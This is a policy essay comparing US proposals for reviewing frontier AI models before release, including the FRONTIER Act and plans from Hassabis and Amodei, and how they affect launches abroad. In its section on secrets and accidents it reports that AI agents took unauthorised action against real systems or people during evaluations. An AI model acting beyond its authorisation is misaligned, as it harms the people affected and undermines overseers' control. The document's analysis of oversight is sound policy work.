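1. Developers voluntarily give the body their most capable models up to 30 days before release. It tests them for hacking ability, biological threats, attempts to get around safeguards and signs of deception.
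2. Once the tests have proved reliable, a model has to pass them before anyone may deploy it in the United States. This could apply to open and closed models from any country.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told Axios he hoped the U.S.-led global AI watchdog he was calling for would be working before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). A week later, Kahn reported in *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) that support for the idea was building.

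The compulsory stage would require a model to pass review before release, but only in the American market. A company could legally launch its model in Kenya while it waited for the result, or after the model had failed. Hassabis hopes other countries would agree on shared standards, which might prevent this, but he doesn't explain how they would accept or reject the American result.

### The FRONTIER Act

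The main House bill on the most capable models is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), developers would have to publish a report on a new model's abilities and risks before or when they deploy it. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed verifier to assess them continuously.

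Neither the report nor the verifier's opinion is permission. But a verifier that finds an "imminent catastrophic risk" must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only if the Secretary finds the risk again. These orders would become the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of such a risk. In June 2026, by contrast, Anthropic had to obey a letter that barely explained the danger.

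The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would cover most early launches abroad. It defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party in "interstate or foreign commerce", and an American company selling access to Kenyans is engaged in foreign commerce. Its definition of a catastrophic risk, which includes death or serious injury to more than 50 people in one incident, does not specify where those people must live.

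However, under the bill, giving someone a model mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. The exception is meant to let outside testers work before launch. A company might try to use it for a trial with customers abroad by arguing that the trial was an evaluation. Regulators or courts would have to decide how many paying users a company can have before an evaluation becomes a release.

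The bill is still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a full House vote by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill still unfinished when the new Congress meets in January 2027 lapses, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

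Three senators have been negotiating a separate bill that would let the government block the release of an unsafe model, though the decision could be challenged in federal court. When *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described the talks in September, the senators had published no text, so it was impossible to tell whether the government could also block a launch abroad.

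### Amodei's plan

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants the duties to start much earlier. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, sets out five principles for a federal law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, gives the details:

- A company assesses the risks each time it begins training a frontier model or starts using one in-house.
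- Government agencies or licensed outside testers examine the model, and the government can block its release, its training or its internal use.
- Outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A much more capable model has to wait before it can help to improve later models.
- The law also limits how fast AI abilities advance across the industry.

Under this plan, the company would assess a model, and officials could block it, before anyone chose which country to launch it in first. It is the only one of these proposals that would always require review before that choice. The plan would also fill much of the gap in current laws on models that companies use only in-house.

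The waiting period would do little to change which countries get a model first. Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days, according to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). As described, the wait limits only the model's use in AI research. The company could sell the model anywhere in the meantime, and might be more eager to because it couldn't yet use it for research. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version and has paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

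| Proposal | When the duty starts | Would it apply before a launch abroad? | Who could stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, voluntary stage | Up to 30 days before release | Only if the company agrees | Nobody |
| Hassabis, compulsory stage | Release in the United States | No | The standards body, for the American market |
| FRONTIER Act | First release to customers in almost any country, with continuous assessment of the largest developers | Yes, but the company needs no approval | The Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency |
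| Amodei's plan | Start of training or first use in-house | Yes | The government |

Amodei's plan can cover everything more easily because it is still an outline. His proposals have met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic" (Terry 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*). Democrats take control of Congress in January and have promised to make AI a priority, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation.

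### How many countries could do their own review?

If the United States runs the only serious review, other countries have to trust it or build their own. Schwab and colleagues looked in twenty jurisdictions for rules or policies on assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen had them in at least three of these areas and eleven in all four, but only five had more than one provision in each area. Just 22% of the provisions were binding law.

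Schwab and colleagues counted legal provisions, not experts or computers, so even the figure of five doesn't mean that five of these places could test a frontier model well. Membership of the network of institutes is also only a rough guide to that ability. Nine of its ten members host no leading developer, but Britain has by far the most experience of testing frontier models before release. Almost none of the evaluation bodies in the survey had the power to act on what they found, so a country might discover a serious fault and be able only to publish it.

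An American or British institute could share the results of its review confidentially with smaller countries. Each government could then decide for itself whether to allow the model, much as Britain does with medicines that other regulators have approved.

An American review that tested mainly in English might also miss weak safeguards in other languages. Kenya's institute took part in the joint exercise on languages, which included Swahili. Joint review would let Kenya test for these weaknesses itself and leave the expensive testing for biological weapons risks to others.

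International negotiations give little reason to expect such countries to get an equal say. Schwab and colleagues note that eleven countries from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its 2024 AI treaty, including five from Latin America but none from Africa. China has called for a global AI organisation open to every country, in place of one led by the United States. A larger membership would give more countries a voice but would probably slow agreement on a pass mark.

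### Would users wait too long?

Reviewing a model before it launches anywhere delays it for everyone, including people in countries that would have allowed it at once. A clinic in Nairobi could wait a month for a better translation tool while the model is tested for hacking ability. If the model turns out to be harmless, the clinic gains nothing from the delay.

Sharing the work would limit the delay. If ten countries each took 30 days and a company went to them in turn, the last would get the model after 300 days, whereas all ten could have it after 30 days if they tested it at the same time. Companies have already accepted delays, as OpenAI did for 13 days with GPT-5.6. But one slow reviewer could hold up a shared launch, so the countries would need a deadline and a rule for what happens if a country misses it.

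### Who pays the reviewer?

Large developers could gain too much influence over the body that judges them. Hassabis expects the industry to provide most of the money for his standards body. The money would pay for skilled staff and computing power that governments have struggled to afford. Developers would also help design the early tests. To limit their influence, he proposes federal oversight, a board that includes independent experts and, eventually, secret tests that the body writes without the companies.

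Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would choose and pay their verifiers, as medical device makers in Europe do with notified bodies. But a verifier would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and disclose its funding sources. It could lose its licence if models it had passed turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had warned the developer and been ignored. A verifier that was lenient to please one client would therefore risk its whole business, but only if the inadequate protection was discovered.

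Companies also influence the law. In October, Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it already was. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic said after the criticism that it would rewrite part of the draft. Six weeks later, Amodei called for the government to have broad power to block models. That position is hard to reconcile with the draft, and legislators have reason to judge such proposals by their wording rather than by the company's reputation for caution.

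### Secrets and accidents

A developer has good reasons not to send its most valuable product to ten governments. A spy or a careless official could leak the weights, and a report on how testers broke the safeguards would be useful to criminals. Much testing doesn't require the weights, though, because foreign testers can send questions to a model on the company's servers. The FRONTIER Act would let developers remove trade secrets and security details from their public reports while giving their verifiers the full versions. Similarly, some countries could see the full report and others a shorter version, but those that saw only the shorter version would have less reason to trust the result.

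Testing can also cause harm. Schwab and colleagues mention that Britain's institute recorded 19 cases, over ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. If every country ran its own tests of dangerous abilities, such accidents would have more chances to happen. This favours having a few well-equipped teams run the riskiest tests and share what they learn.

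### Developers in countries that stay out

ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* points out that access to the US market is the only incentive Hassabis offers developers for submitting to an American review. That may be enough for a company hoping to sell to American businesses, but it is a weak incentive for a Chinese developer that earns its money elsewhere or gives its model weights away.

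Amodei would restrict China's access to chips, foreign data centres and the answers of American models, so that American companies could slow down and their models could wait without Chinese developers catching up. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese developers. A 90-day wait would use up between a quarter and half of that lead if it delayed American progress by the full 90 days. The actual loss should be smaller, since researchers could keep working with their older models.

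Countries that won't accept each other's reviews may still be willing to warn each other. Amodei welcomes steps the White House has taken towards an incident-reporting hotline with China. If a Chinese model caused a serious accident in Brazil, China could use the hotline to warn American regulators before the same fault appeared in an American product, and neither government would have to give up any control over its own developers.
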